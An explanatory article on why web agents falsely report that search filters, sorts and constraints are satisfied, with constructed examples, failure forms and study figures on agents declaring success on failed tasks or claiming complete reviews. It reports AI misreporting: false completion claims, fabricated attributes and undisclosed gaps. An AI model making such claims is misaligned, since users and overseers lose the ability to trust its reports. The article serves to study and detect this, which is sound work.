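# False claims by web agents that filters and constraints are satisfied: causes and detection

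## How a web agent reads a page, sets a filter and reports back

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser for a user. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls through one or more websites, then reports what it found or did. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all document tools for building such agents, and open-source versions also exist. Many web tasks are searches under constraints, such as a price ceiling, a date range or a distance from home. The agent's reply therefore tends to include an assurance that the constraints hold, for example that a filter is on or that a product meets a criterion. Such an assurance is a *satisfaction claim*. Some satisfaction claims are false, and a user who reads only the reply cannot tell which.

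In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked Browser Use, an open-source agent, to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, on the used-car site CarMax. The agent answered with a list of cars "for sale near Kentwood", but one was in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and another was in Murrieta, California.

### The loop

The model controls the browser through a surrounding program, the *harness*. On each turn, the harness gives the model an *observation*, which is whatever it captures of the page at that moment. The model writes out some reasoning and names an action, such as clicking a particular button. The harness performs the action and captures a new observation, which starts the next turn. The record of a run, with its observations, reasoning, actions and final reply, is the *trajectory*.

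In the sample code of Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for letting its Claude models control a desktop, the loop ends when the model replies without requesting another action, and a comment there reads "No more tool use; task complete". The loop can also end at a cap on the number of turns. It does not check the screen before stopping. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more formal ending on its self-hosted imitations of sites such as Amazon and Booking. The agent either sends a final message or declares the task impossible, and both are actions like any other. In either design, this *completion signal* establishes little more than that the agent has stopped. *Structured Interaction, Visual Localization, and Robust Execution for Complex Web Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry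 whose logs record SUCCESS for every run in which the agent terminated normally and gave an answer, while the competition's evaluator decides whether the answer was right.

Harnesses also differ in what they send back after an action. Google has the developer's program return a new screenshot and the current web address each time. Playwright is a widely used browser-automation tool, and its manual page *Snapshots* says that most actions automatically return a fresh description of the page, though a developer can switch this off. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* allows a click to return only a short acknowledgment such as "Clicked element ref_3", and Claude typically looks at the page after a group of actions rather than after each one. Until it looks, the agent has a record of its actions but not of their effects. Anthropic's desktop documentation warns that Claude "sometimes acts as if its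 actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results", and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after every step.

The agent's own notes can also mislead it. The agent in *WebChallenger* (2026) keeps a history of its actions, and after it fills in a field, the history gains a line of the form "Entered value of ... into ...", with the value and the name of the field. The line accurately records the typing, but it would be the same if a price filter still needed another click to take effect.

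### What the agent receives

A web agent receives a page as an image, as text, or as both. OpenAI, for example, offers developers one method that uses screenshots and mouse actions and another that uses page text and controls. The image is usually a screenshot of the *viewport*, the part of the page visible without scrolling. The text may be the page's plain wording or an *accessibility tree*, a structured outline that browsers build for screen readers. Each element in the tree has a role (link, checkbox, heading), a label and sometimes a value. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows the same wiki home page in several forms. A link appears in the HTML source inside a tag with many attributes, in the tree as a role, a label and a note that an agent can click it, and in the screenshot as coloured text.

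Yin and colleagues reproduce a full text observation from their imitation Amazon, where the task is to put the cheapest electronics item in the cart. The observation opens with the instruction, the last action and the web address, which ends in "sort=price-asc". The tree follows, with a menu labelled "Sort by" set to "Price: low to high" and then the items, where a charging cable at $7.99 comes before a Bluetooth speaker at $24.99. An agent with this observation can confirm the sorting from the address, the menu and the order of the prices. The screenshot-only agents in the same study cannot check the address, because their harness logs the address and the last action without showing either to the model. A reviewer who later notices from the logged address that a filter is missing may therefore be relying on evidence the agent never saw.

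*ANGLER* (2026) gives the agent both the tree and a screenshot of the viewport, so each covers some of the gaps in the other. The tree can omit visual cues. For example, Playwright's manual shows the tree of a small to-do list with three filter links, "All", "Active" and "Completed", and nothing in the text marks which one is on. A screenshot might show the active filter highlighted. But a viewport screenshot leaves out anything beyond the visible part of the page. Xue and colleagues note that two of the agents they tested, SeeAct and Agent-E, capture the full length of the page, while Browser Use, Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator capture only the visible portion.

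Text observations are also limited. Anthropic's page-reading tool returns only visible elements unless off-screen ones are requested, and Anthropic instructs developers to cap the output at 50,000 characters. Yin and colleagues limit the conversation to 26,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a run exceeds that limit, their harness replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts. By the time an agent writes its reply, it may no longer have its view of the page from when it set a filter.

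### Where a page keeps its filters

A filter on a shopping or listing page shows up in several places, most obviously in the control itself, such as a ticked box, a slider or a number in the price field. Whether a set control means the filter has been applied depends on the site's design. IBM's Carbon Design System, a published set of interface guidelines, describes filters with instant updates, where the results change with each selection, and filters with batch updates, where the user makes several selections and then takes another action to apply them. An older edition adds that this action is most commonly pressing an "Apply filter" button, after which the data refresh once. The European Environment Agency's design guide recommends batch updates for phones and large data sets. A price box that shows "20,000" can therefore mean that the filter is active on one site but not yet applied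 on another.

Many sites repeat the active filters as a row of small removable labels near the results. Baymard Institute, which studies the usability of online shops, found no such overview on 32% of 60 top shopping sites, and its *What Is an Ecommerce Filter?* reports that 20% of shopping sites fail to keep applied filters visible while the user browses. A missing label therefore proves little on a site that never shows labels, but it is strong evidence that a filter is not active if the site labels every other active filter.

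The web address may include the filters and sort order as parameters, as in the "sort=price-asc" above. The page may also show a result count, which the European Environment Agency recommends displaying so that users can see how far their input has narrowed the list. If the count does not change after the agent applies a new filter, the filter may have failed, or every item may already have satisfied it.

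The last kind of evidence is the results themselves. One car priced above the ceiling is enough to show that a price filter isn't working, but a full page of cars below the ceiling doesn't confirm that it is, since the same cars might have appeared without the filter.

These places can disagree because they change at different times. The control changes when someone uses it. The labels, the address, the count and the results generally change only after the site has processed a request, and on a batch design the site sends no request until the user presses Apply. Faults can also occur after that. Yin and colleagues build such faults into their sites, modelling them on real ones: clicks that the page silently ignores, stale data from the server, and "Saved" messages for changes that never reached it. The instructions that Xue and colleagues give their automatic judge list three ways a filter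 can fail to apply: "missing selection, missing confirmation, or no visible effect in results". Entering a number in a price box without pressing Apply is an example of missing confirmation.

### A constructed example: the used hybrid

In this invented example, a user asks a web agent to search a used-car site for the cheapest hybrid from model years 2018 to 2021, priced at $20,000 or less and located within 50 miles. The agent sets the fuel type, years and distance, and all three filters take effect. It then types 20,000 into the price box but never presses Apply. It reads the first page of results but not the second, and replies that all filters are applied and that the cheapest match costs $18,900.

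| Place on the site | State when the agent replies |
|---|---|
| Price box | 20,000 |
| Labels of active filters | Hybrid; 2018–2021; within 50 miles |
| Web address | Fuel, years and distance, but no price |
| Result count | Unchanged since before the agent typed the price |
| Sorting | Best match |
| Results, page one | A car at $18,900 that meets every limit; another at $23,400 |
| Results, page two | A car at $17,250 that meets every limit |

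The reply is partly true. The car the agent picked does cost $18,900, and it is a hybrid that meets the age, price and distance limits. A user can easily confirm this by opening the listing, which makes the rest of the reply more believable even though it is harder to check.

The agent's statement about the filters is a *contradicted claim*, one that its own observations show to be false. The site labels the other three filters but not the price, and the list includes a $23,400 car. "Cheapest" is also false, but the agent would have had to open page two to find that out. Page one shows no cheaper match, but the results are sorted by "best match", so a cheaper one could appear further down the list. This makes "cheapest" an *unsupported claim*, one that the agent's observations neither confirm nor refute. Xue and colleagues found a similar case on a jobs site, where Browser Use called a listing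 one of the "most recent" without having used the sort function.

The two errors also have separate causes. If the agent had pressed Apply, its statement about the filters would have been true and the $23,400 car would have disappeared, but the $17,250 car might still have been on page two.

### Claim, action and outcome

In the example, the *action* is typing a number, the *claim* is that the filter is on, and the *outcome* is an unfiltered list and the wrong car. Anyone judging the run has to distinguish these three things. The judging rules in *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on building web agents around skills, rank the requests that the site received as the first source of evidence, the page after the action as the second, and the agent's own messages as the last and "never decisive". A claimed success with no matching request or page state counts as a failure, and a claimed failure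 does not cancel a success that the requests or the page show. One of OpenAI's sample programs, in which the model fills in a form for a visitor badge, uses a similar separation. The program prints the model's answer only after checking that the text on the page is "Badge ready: Mira", and otherwise stops with an error.

False claims and failed tasks often occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose the agent had read both pages, picked the $17,250 car, and still reported that the price filter was on. The user would have the right car and a false account of how the agent found it. (If the instruction had been to *use* the price filter, *Back to Basics* would still fail the run, because its rules require the agent to use any control the instruction names.) Or suppose the agent had replied that it could not get the price filter to work and that $18,900 was the lowest price on the first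 page. It would have failed the task without saying anything false. A run can even fail with no claim at all. Yin and colleagues count a run as a "belief failure" when the agent declares it finished although a required change is missing, even if the agent never claims success. On the leaderboard in *WebPageBench* (2026), the gap between declared and actual completion reaches 41 percentage points.

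A false claim does not establish deception, which means asserting something one believes to be untrue in order to make somebody believe it. A charge of deception therefore needs evidence of intent, which the reply and the page do not supply. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a case similar to the used-car one, in which an agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike, the agent tried to switch to Mark's chat. The switch failed and the screen still showed Mike's chat, but the agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's message to Mike. Zhang and colleagues classify this as a hallucinated action, meaning a wrong action that results from fabricated or misperceived information. An unchecked assumption about a click is enough to explain this error without any plan to mislead Mike, and it would also be enough to explain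 the false claim about the price filter.

The agent's written reasoning could shift that judgment. "Price entered, filters done" would suggest a mistake, while "The price filter did not take, but the user will not look" would suggest deception. This evidence is limited, because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its reply.

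## Forms the false claim takes

Published accounts of failed runs often record what an agent did but not what it told the user. For example, Xue and colleagues designed their automatic judge to ignore the final reply because some agents, such as SeeAct, do not return one, and other agents' replies often contain invented details. A run can therefore be reported as a filtering failure even though nobody has shown that the agent told the user anything false.

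*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) distinguishes selection errors from hallucinations. An incorrect setting or an unmet constraint is a selection error, whatever the agent reports afterwards. A hallucination is a statement about the page or the agent's own actions that the evidence contradicts or does not support. One run can contain both. The cases below include both kinds of error, and several of the best-known ones are wrong actions with no false claim on record.

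### A filter or sort the agent never used

In the jobs search mentioned in the previous section, the user wanted full-time medical health and safety jobs in the United States that required one to three years of experience. Browser Use had not sorted the list, but it began its reply "Here are the most recent full-time medical health and safety jobs". The missing sort shows only that this claim was unsupported, because the jobs it listed could have been the newest by chance. A newer posting date further down the page would have contradicted the claim.

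The CarMax reply is worse. It described its cars as "near Kentwood", but the first one listed was in Kenosha, on the other side of Lake Michigan, with a $199 shipping charge. This false claim is unusually easy to catch because the reply gave each car's location. Xue and colleagues do not trace the error to a particular step, so the agent may have skipped the distance filter or used one that failed, but the claim is false in either case.

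*Back to Basics* describes a similar omission that did not change the outcome. The task was to search a map site for coffee, set the minimum rating to 4.0 stars and open the page of a café called Cedar Cup Coffee. Fara1.5-4B, a small web agent from Microsoft, opened the right café but left the rating filter at "Any". Because the instruction names the café, the final page would look the same with or without the filter, and a reviewer who checked only that page would pass the run. The agent's error was a missing action, and it would have made a false claim only if it had then reported that it set the rating.

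Omitting a filter is sometimes acceptable. Xue and colleagues instruct their judge to accept an unfiltered page if it already displays every available item and the agent picks one that meets the requirements. If a site has only six job postings, all dated and on one screen, an agent can find the newest by reading them. The reviewer must then confirm that the page showed every posting, which a screenshot of the visible portion may not prove.

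### A filter that did not take effect

The used-car example in the previous section is one such case, since the agent typed in the price but never pressed Apply. The clearest documented evidence concerns sliders. *Back to Basics* gave ten small open-weight agents 11 tasks that required a slider and 6 that required drawing a signature. The agents succeeded in 12.4% of these attempts. In 72% of the failures, the agent reached the correct slider or drawing area but went wrong during the gesture or immediately after it.

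According to the paper, this happens because an agent usually plans the whole slider drag from one screenshot but can see the resulting value only after release. A small error in position therefore sets the filter to the wrong value. Agents that set a slider exactly often used the arrow keys or typed the number instead of dragging.

These wrong actions become false claims when the agent reports the range as set. A reviewer who relies on the list of actions will have trouble noticing, because the list shows a drag on the right slider but not the value where the slider stopped or whether the results changed. *Back to Basics* defines the slider step as running from the first drag until the filter takes effect, so a drag alone does not complete it.

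An agent can also enter information without committing it in tasks other than searches. In one task from the benchmark *WebArena-Pro* (2026), an agent running Kimi 3.1 Pro had to prepare a sales order in a business application. It gathered the customer's details from two other applications and filled in the order, but reached its 50-step limit before saving it. The last screenshot showed the order marked "Not Saved". This too is an incomplete action rather than a false claim.

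A setting can also take effect and then be lost. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent shopping on WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent correctly selected the options the user had asked for, but the page looked unchanged, and a monitoring program warned the agent that it was making no progress. The agent left the page, which cleared the selections, and later bought the product without them. As described, the error is a wrong action rather than a false claim, but a screenshot from the middle of this run would show the right options selected. A reviewer therefore needs evidence from after the agent's last change of page, as well as from when it used the control.

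If the site keeps an event log, it can resolve some of these cases. Events in *WebPageBench* record what the application registered, regardless of how the page looked. The benchmark has a category for filters but no released tasks in it, so its published scores provide little evidence about this form of false claim.

### A range that is wrong or too broad

OpenAI's Operator had to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on Kelley Blue Book, a car-pricing site, and sort them by highest price. It set the year filter to 2001–2012 instead. Xue and colleagues quote no reply from Operator, so the case documents only a wrong action, not a false claim. If Operator had told the user that the list covered 2004 to 2012, the year filter on the page would have shown that the claim was false.

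A second Operator case also involves a wrong action but no quoted claim. The user wanted United or American flights from London to New York arriving between 8 and 11 p.m., and Operator failed to adjust the time slider correctly on the flight-tracking site FlightAware. Filter and sorting mistakes like this one were the largest group of Operator's failures.

The harm done by an overly broad range depends on the rest of the search. The 2001–2012 filter lets in three unwanted model years but still includes every car the user wanted. The results are sorted from highest price to lowest, so the older cars will probably be well down the list, and the top result may still be correct. If the user had asked for the lowest prices first, cars from 2001 to 2003 could easily have filled the first page.

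A range that is too narrow is harder to spot. If the user wants shirts under $50 and the agent filters for shirts under $25, every shirt on the page meets the user's limit and nothing in the results looks wrong, but the shirts between $25 and $50 are missing. The agent could truthfully say that all the shirts shown cost less than $50, but not that it has shown all the shirts under $50.

Xue and colleagues instruct their judge to fail a run for an error in either direction. Their examples of failures include that $50 case, a filter of $0–$200 where the user asked for $25–$200, and a filter of "2+ beds" where the user asked for exactly two. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether the agent followed the instruction, but it is stricter than a test of whether the agent's reply is true, so a failing grade alone does not show that the agent made a false claim.

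### A keyword search in place of filters

Another task asked for the lowest-priced Samsung or LG monitors between 27 and 32 inches with a 4K IPS panel. Three agents each typed a single, loosely structured query into the search box. Xue and colleagues present this as hasty keyword searching and quote no replies, so they document a wrong action but no false claim.

A search query that lists all the requirements is easy to mistake for a filtered search. Results pages commonly repeat the query above the list, so a screenshot may show "4K IPS Samsung LG" in large letters over a set of monitors. But a search engine matches words, so it can return a 24-inch model whose description mentions the 27-inch version and miss a suitable monitor whose seller wrote "UHD" instead of "4K". Under the judge's instructions, such a search fails because "it cannot guarantee that all results meet the requirements".

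That rule concerns the method, and a claim about one monitor can be justified even if the method was bad. If the agent opened the product page and the specifications list a 32-inch 4K IPS panel from LG, it can support the claim that this monitor qualifies. It still can't support "lowest-priced", because the query may have missed cheaper monitors that also qualify. Operator handled a comparable request better when it used the site's filters to find open-box 8K Samsung televisions.

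### The right filters and the wrong item

Correct filters can make a reviewer less careful. Rosset and colleagues had outside annotators judge runs by Fara-7B, an earlier model in the same family as the café agent. The annotators judged each run unaided, then saw an automatic verifier's verdict and reasoning. One annotator described changing their mind about several runs after seeing the verifier's assessment.

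In the first case, the user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several constraints. The agent filtered for certified cars from 2019 or later within 200 miles and sorted them by price, lowest first. The annotator was inclined to trust the result because the setup was correct. The verifier then flagged a cheaper listing that was still visible in the filtered results. The annotator concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step".

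The remark does not quote the agent's reply, but an agent that names one car when asked for the cheapest is at least implicitly claiming that this car is the cheapest. The cheaper listing makes that claim false. A statement that the filters were on would have been true, so checking the filters does not catch this error.

The cheaper Porsche was visible, so the agent's observations contradicted its claim. In the used-hybrid example, the cheaper car was on a second page that the agent never opened, so its observations did not contradict "cheapest". Rosset and colleagues call this second kind of error an *omission*, meaning that the agent did not view everything it needed to. Their example is an agent that has to name the highest-ranked team in the National Hockey League's Western Conference and checks only one of the conference's two divisions. Their scheme counts both omissions and contradictions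 as failures. A reviewer can check for a contradiction by comparing the chosen item with the others on the screen, but checking for an omission requires working out which pages are missing from the record.

### A site-wide filter taken as proof about one item

The same annotator described a house-cleaning task involving Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services. The user needed weekly cleaning, and the agent selected a weekly filter on one platform. The annotator initially took this to show that the requirement was met. But the agent recommended a provider from a different source, and nothing in the run confirmed that the provider offered weekly cleaning.

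By recommending the provider, the agent implied that it met the weekly requirement. That claim was unsupported because the provider was not among the results that the agent had filtered. The provider may well clean weekly, and Rosset and colleagues report no evidence that it doesn't. The annotator described this as the difference between platform-level filtering and provider-level verification.

Even when the item comes from the filtered list, the filter may cover less than it seems to. Suppose a clothing site's filter for size M returns every shirt that comes in M in at least one colour. A user who wants a black shirt in M could apply both filters and get a shirt that the shop stocks in black in other sizes and in M in other colours, but not in black in M. The filters would be on and the results correct by the site's rules, but only the product page, with both options selected, would show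 whether the user could buy the shirt.

### An attribute the page never showed

The annotator's third case concerned UPS Access Points, which are shops and other places to collect or drop off parcels. The agent clearly identified the locations and listed services for each. The services sounded normal for UPS, and the annotator initially gave credit for them. The annotator then rechecked the screenshots and found that none of them showed the listed services.

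Here the agent did make a claim, but the claim had no basis in the evidence. Rosset and colleagues call this *fabrication*, even if the claim happens to be true, and some of those locations might have offered exactly those services. This form is difficult to catch because reviewers often have the same background knowledge as the model and use it in place of the missing evidence without noticing, as the annotator admitted doing.

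In a milder version, common in online shops, the agent looks at a product's title and infers an attribute that the title doesn't state. Ji and colleagues built a system that detects failures during a run and keeps short lessons from the recoveries it judges successful. One lesson from WebShop is not to infer size, colour, material or compatibility from the title alone. Another is to check a missing attribute through the visible options, or choose a different product, instead of claiming that the product has it.

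Sometimes the page shows the attribute but the agent reports it wrongly. In another run described by Rosset and colleagues, an agent researching an image-captioning model reported a 6.2% improvement on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. To find a contradicted claim like this, a reviewer would have to compare the figures, not just confirm that the agent visited the right page.

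An agent can also falsely claim that something does not exist. In a *WebArena-Pro* task, the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 5.5, had to publish a page titled "my summer vacation" in the note-taking application Notion. It concluded that there was no such page and stopped, while other agents found the page and published it. Another of the WebShop lessons is that an agent should not conclude that no matching item exists after checking one irrelevant page of results. An agent that sets too narrow a price range could make the same mistake, and a reviewer who sees the empty list might take it as confirmation.

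Rosset and colleagues accept some claims of absence, such as "no online booking available" when none of the pages shows a way to book and it is not common knowledge that one exists. They also accept a correct answer whose support is visible but unstated. For example, if the user asked for female cardiologists and the photographs confirm the choice, the reply does not have to say so.

An agent can also fail and report the failure accurately. In a different *WebArena-Pro* task, the agent Codex, running GPT 6.1 Sol, had to create six files in an online drive. It generated all six on its own machine but did not finish creating them in the drive, and it correctly said in its final answer that one was still missing.

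### Signs of each form

A single run can show more than one of these forms, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

| Form | Telltale sign | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or sort used | "Most recent", "cheapest" or "near" in the reply, with no matching action | The list of actions, then the dates, prices or locations in the results |
| Filter did not take effect | The control shows a value, but the results still include items it should exclude | The page after the agent's last change; the site's event log, if there is one |
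| Wrong range | One end of the range differs from the instruction | Both ends of the range, in the filter labels or the web address |
| Keyword search in place of filters | The requirements appear in the search box and no filter is active | The search box, then the specifications of the chosen item |
| Right filters, wrong item | A better item appears in the same list | The other items on the screen, and any pages the agent did not open |
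| Site-wide filter taken as proof | The chosen item comes from another source, or the filter covers only part of the requirement | The item's own page, with the required options selected |
| Attribute never shown | A plausible detail that no page displays | The page text and screenshots from the whole run |

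## How often agents declare success that the record does not confirm

None of the studies in this section directly measures how often agents falsely claim to have applied filters on live shops. Some count declarations of success on runs that failed, one counts claims about how much the agent checked, and two count wrong filters or wrong purchases, whatever the agent said about them.

The percentages also have different denominators. A study can report false claims as a share of all runs, of failed runs, or of the runs that the agent called finished. Only the last figure lets a user judge how far to trust an agent's claim that it has finished. Studies rarely report it, though some publish enough data to calculate it.

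### Completion signals on imitation websites

Of the studies that compare an agent's declaration with an independent record, *WebPageBench* has the tasks most like shopping. Its 152 tasks use six imitation Russian-language sites, including a marketplace, a hotel search and a rail ticket office. Sixty-five tasks were written by hand, and the other 87 repeat some of those with a different control, such as a typed date instead of a pop-up calendar, or with a dark colour theme. A run succeeds only if the site's event log satisfies every condition of the task. The leaderboard covers 24 model-harness pairings, each of which attempted every task once.

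The widest gap belongs to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna in a harness called OpenManus. It declared all 152 tasks finished but had completed only 59% of them, which makes the gap 41 points. The same model also ran in four other harnesses. Multiplying the published rates by 152 gives these counts:

| Harness | Tasks completed | Failed runs | Failed runs declared finished | Share of "finished" runs that had failed |
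|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | 90 | 62 | 62 | 41% |
| Browser Use | 107 | 45 | 44 | 29% |
| Ouroboros, fresh memory for each task | 121 | 31 | 11 | 8% |
| Ouroboros, memory shared between tasks | 106 | 46 | 6 | 6% |
| OpenHands | 95 | 57 | 5 | 5% |

The same model's completion signal was therefore wrong 41% of the time in one harness and 5% in another. The harnesses differ in their prompts and in what they show the model (OpenHands supplies only page text, while OpenManus adds a screenshot), and the leaderboard doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

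An agent that fails often can have a wide gap without being unusually prone to false declarations. Gemini-3.8-flash in OpenManus has the best score of all 24 pairings, 82%, and a gap of only 18 points, but it also declared every task finished, including the 27 it failed. Its gap is narrower only because it failed less often. The eight pairings that use OpenManus or Browser Use declared 325 of their 330 failed runs finished, so the completion signal in those two harnesses carries almost no information about success.

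The five OpenHands pairings declared a much smaller share of their failed runs finished, only 14 of 377. But a missing completion signal is weak evidence that the agent recognised a failure, because many OpenHands runs ended without one whether or not the agent had succeeded. Gemini-3.8-flash, for example, completed 87 tasks in OpenHands but never signalled completion on 18 of them. Crashed runs also count as runs without a signal, and the leaderboard does not record how many there were.

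In five of the 24 pairings, the agent completed more tasks than it declared finished. Four of these use OpenHands, and the fifth is Fara-1.5-9B, which works from screenshots alone. It completed 97 tasks and declared 87 finished, but 12 of those 87 had failed. The larger Fara-1.5-27B completed 95 tasks and declared 95 finished, but 11 of the runs it declared finished had failed, and it never declared 11 of its successes. Because these errors cancel out, the gap between the two counts is zero. The leaderboard's column for tasks both declared and completed is therefore a better guide than the gap to how far to trust an agent.

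All these figures count completion signals, regardless of what the agent wrote to the user, and none of the tasks is in the filter category. The comparison between harnesses still applies to filtered searches, where a reviewer needs to know how a particular harness produces its "done" before drawing conclusions from it.

### Claims of success in apps and customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports a higher figure, 75.8%, for how often agents claim success on tasks they have failed. The agents work in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps for email, payments, music, shopping and similar uses. They operate these apps through programming commands and never see a web page. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database, and automatic tests then check whether it made the required changes. The agent wrote "success" in 1,425 of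 the 1,879 failed runs in which it wrote either word.

The 75.8% is a share of failed runs in which the agent gave an explicit verdict, and it covers only two of the four agent designs. Advani excluded the other two because they never wrote "fail", much like the agents in OpenManus, so their verdicts carried no information. The two remaining designs also produced 1,042 runs that stopped without a verdict. If all of those runs failed, counting them would lower the share of failures falsely reported as successes to about 49%.

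The share of "success" verdicts that were false is more relevant to a user. In Advani's counts, it was 1,425 of 2,014, or 71%. This is much worse than anything in the table above, but Advani tested old models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, which failed most of their runs. When an agent usually fails and usually reports success, most of its reports will be false. A better agent would make far fewer false reports even if it reported success just as often.

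Advani's other dataset has 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark, with newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed less often here, in 1,730 conversations. Advani labelled a failure a false success if the agent's last message contained wording such as "has been processed" and no admission such as "I cannot". A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them. The 616 false successes were 36% of the failures but, because failures were less common, only 6% of all conversations. If every successful conversation also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the success claims were false.

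False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. They made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani hypothesizes that agents make fewer false claims to people who can check them, but does not conclude this, because there was only one such setting, it had 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in other ways. Someone who gives a search to a web agent and reads only the reply is in much the same position as the airline customer, who could not check the result independently.

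Differences between models were just as large. On tau2-bench, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The latter was trained to reason at length before answering, which evidently did not protect it against the error.

On AppWorld, agents that failed a task were more likely to claim success when the task was easier. They did so in 88.2% of failures at the lowest of three difficulty levels, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the highest. Easier tasks didn't necessarily produce more false claims in total, because agents presumably failed them less often. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success also tended to stop sooner, after an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

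The share was also higher for Spotify (94.5%) than for Amazon (65.2%). Advani attributes this to Amazon tasks requiring a concrete change, such as placing an order, which makes failure harder to hide, while Spotify tasks mostly involve reading. If that is right, a filtered search is probably closer to the Spotify tasks, because a wrong filter doesn't result in a missing order or receipt that someone could notice. But this is an extrapolation, and Advani says it remains open whether the results extend to web navigation.

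Both datasets count only claims that a whole task succeeded, so their false successes would not include a case where an agent booked the right flight but misreported the baggage allowance.

### Claims about how much the agent checked

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting claims about a single criterion, though it tested agents on reviewing files rather than shopping. The agents had to review a folder of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a collection of mathematical proofs, and report how they had scoped the review. Each folder was small enough to fit in every model's context window, so agents did not skip files for lack of space.

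The test covered twelve models and five scenarios, with 20 runs of each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. A program used the agents' records to determine which files each agent had read. It counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then compared each agent's report with the list of unread files.

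Agents disclosed the gap in only 19.6% of the incomplete reviews. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% and did not mention that anything was missing in 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. The combined share of misleading reviews ranged from 59% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Explicit false claims should be counted separately from omissions, because leaving out a fact is different from asserting a falsehood. Separating them changes the order of the models considerably. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 65.9%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 73.7% and 8.8%. A check that compares each statement in the reply with the record would catch most of Qwen's misleading reports but miss most of Grok's.

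An explicit claim of this kind is contradicted in the sense used here, because the agent's record shows that it never opened the file. The nearest equivalents in a web search are "I checked all the results" and "this is the cheapest". The agent that skipped page two in the used-hybrid search made the same sort of error as an agent that skips a file. The claim "the price filter is on" is less similar, because it concerns the state of a control and not how much the agent read.

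These percentages should not be applied to other settings. Smyth and colleagues made their scenarios demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they designed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus. An agent that has to read one page listing eight cars would presumably overclaim less often.

Two other findings by Smyth and colleagues seem more likely to hold elsewhere. First, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the length of the record does not show whether "I checked everything" is true. Second, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their users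 had a warning.

Delegating parts of the work to additional agents did not solve the problem. In a separate experiment with six models, instructions to delegate led to more complete reviews. However, depending on the model, 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose that they were incomplete.

Not every model has a stable rate of false reporting that a buyer could look up. In OpenHands, only 5 of GPT-5.6-luna's 97 completion signals were wrong, but in the file reviews it admitted that it had not finished in only 3 of 78 incomplete runs. The tasks and the kind of statement differ so much that neither number predicts the other.

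Developers also test for this behaviour and publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, the cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a vendor's blog post about Anthropic's system card for those two models, gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

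That would be a large improvement, but it seems inconsistent with the file reviews, where Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. Both figures could be right, because a model might describe the code it wrote accurately and still exaggerate how much it read. The 39 of 53 also excludes the 47 runs in which Fable 5 opened every file. A low rate on coding summaries is not evidence that the model reports filters correctly.

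### Wrong filters and wrong purchases

The best evidence about filters on live sites comes from Xue and colleagues (2025), who tested six agents on 300 tasks across 136 websites and had people judge every run. They also classified the failures of OpenAI's Operator, the most successful of the six. Filter and sorting errors made up 57.7% of those failures, and navigation errors made up 19.6%.

The filter category covers filters that the agent set incorrectly and filters that it never applied. It may miss some cases, because the study counts incomplete steps separately, such as filling in a form without pressing "Submit". For example, typing a price into a box without clicking "Apply" could reasonably go in either category.

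Operator completed 61% of the tasks, so if the categorized failures are typical, filter and sorting errors caused roughly 22% of all its runs to fail. Still, Xue and colleagues found that Operator used filters more effectively than the other agents and often went back to correct a missing or wrong one. Four of the other five agents completed only about 30% of the tasks, and a high share of filter errors can mean that an agent has fewer failures of other kinds.

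Operator could have misreported each filter error, but the study doesn't count how often it did. The 22% is therefore only a rough guide to how often a false claim about a filter or sort order was possible in 2025. Current agents may well make fewer such errors.

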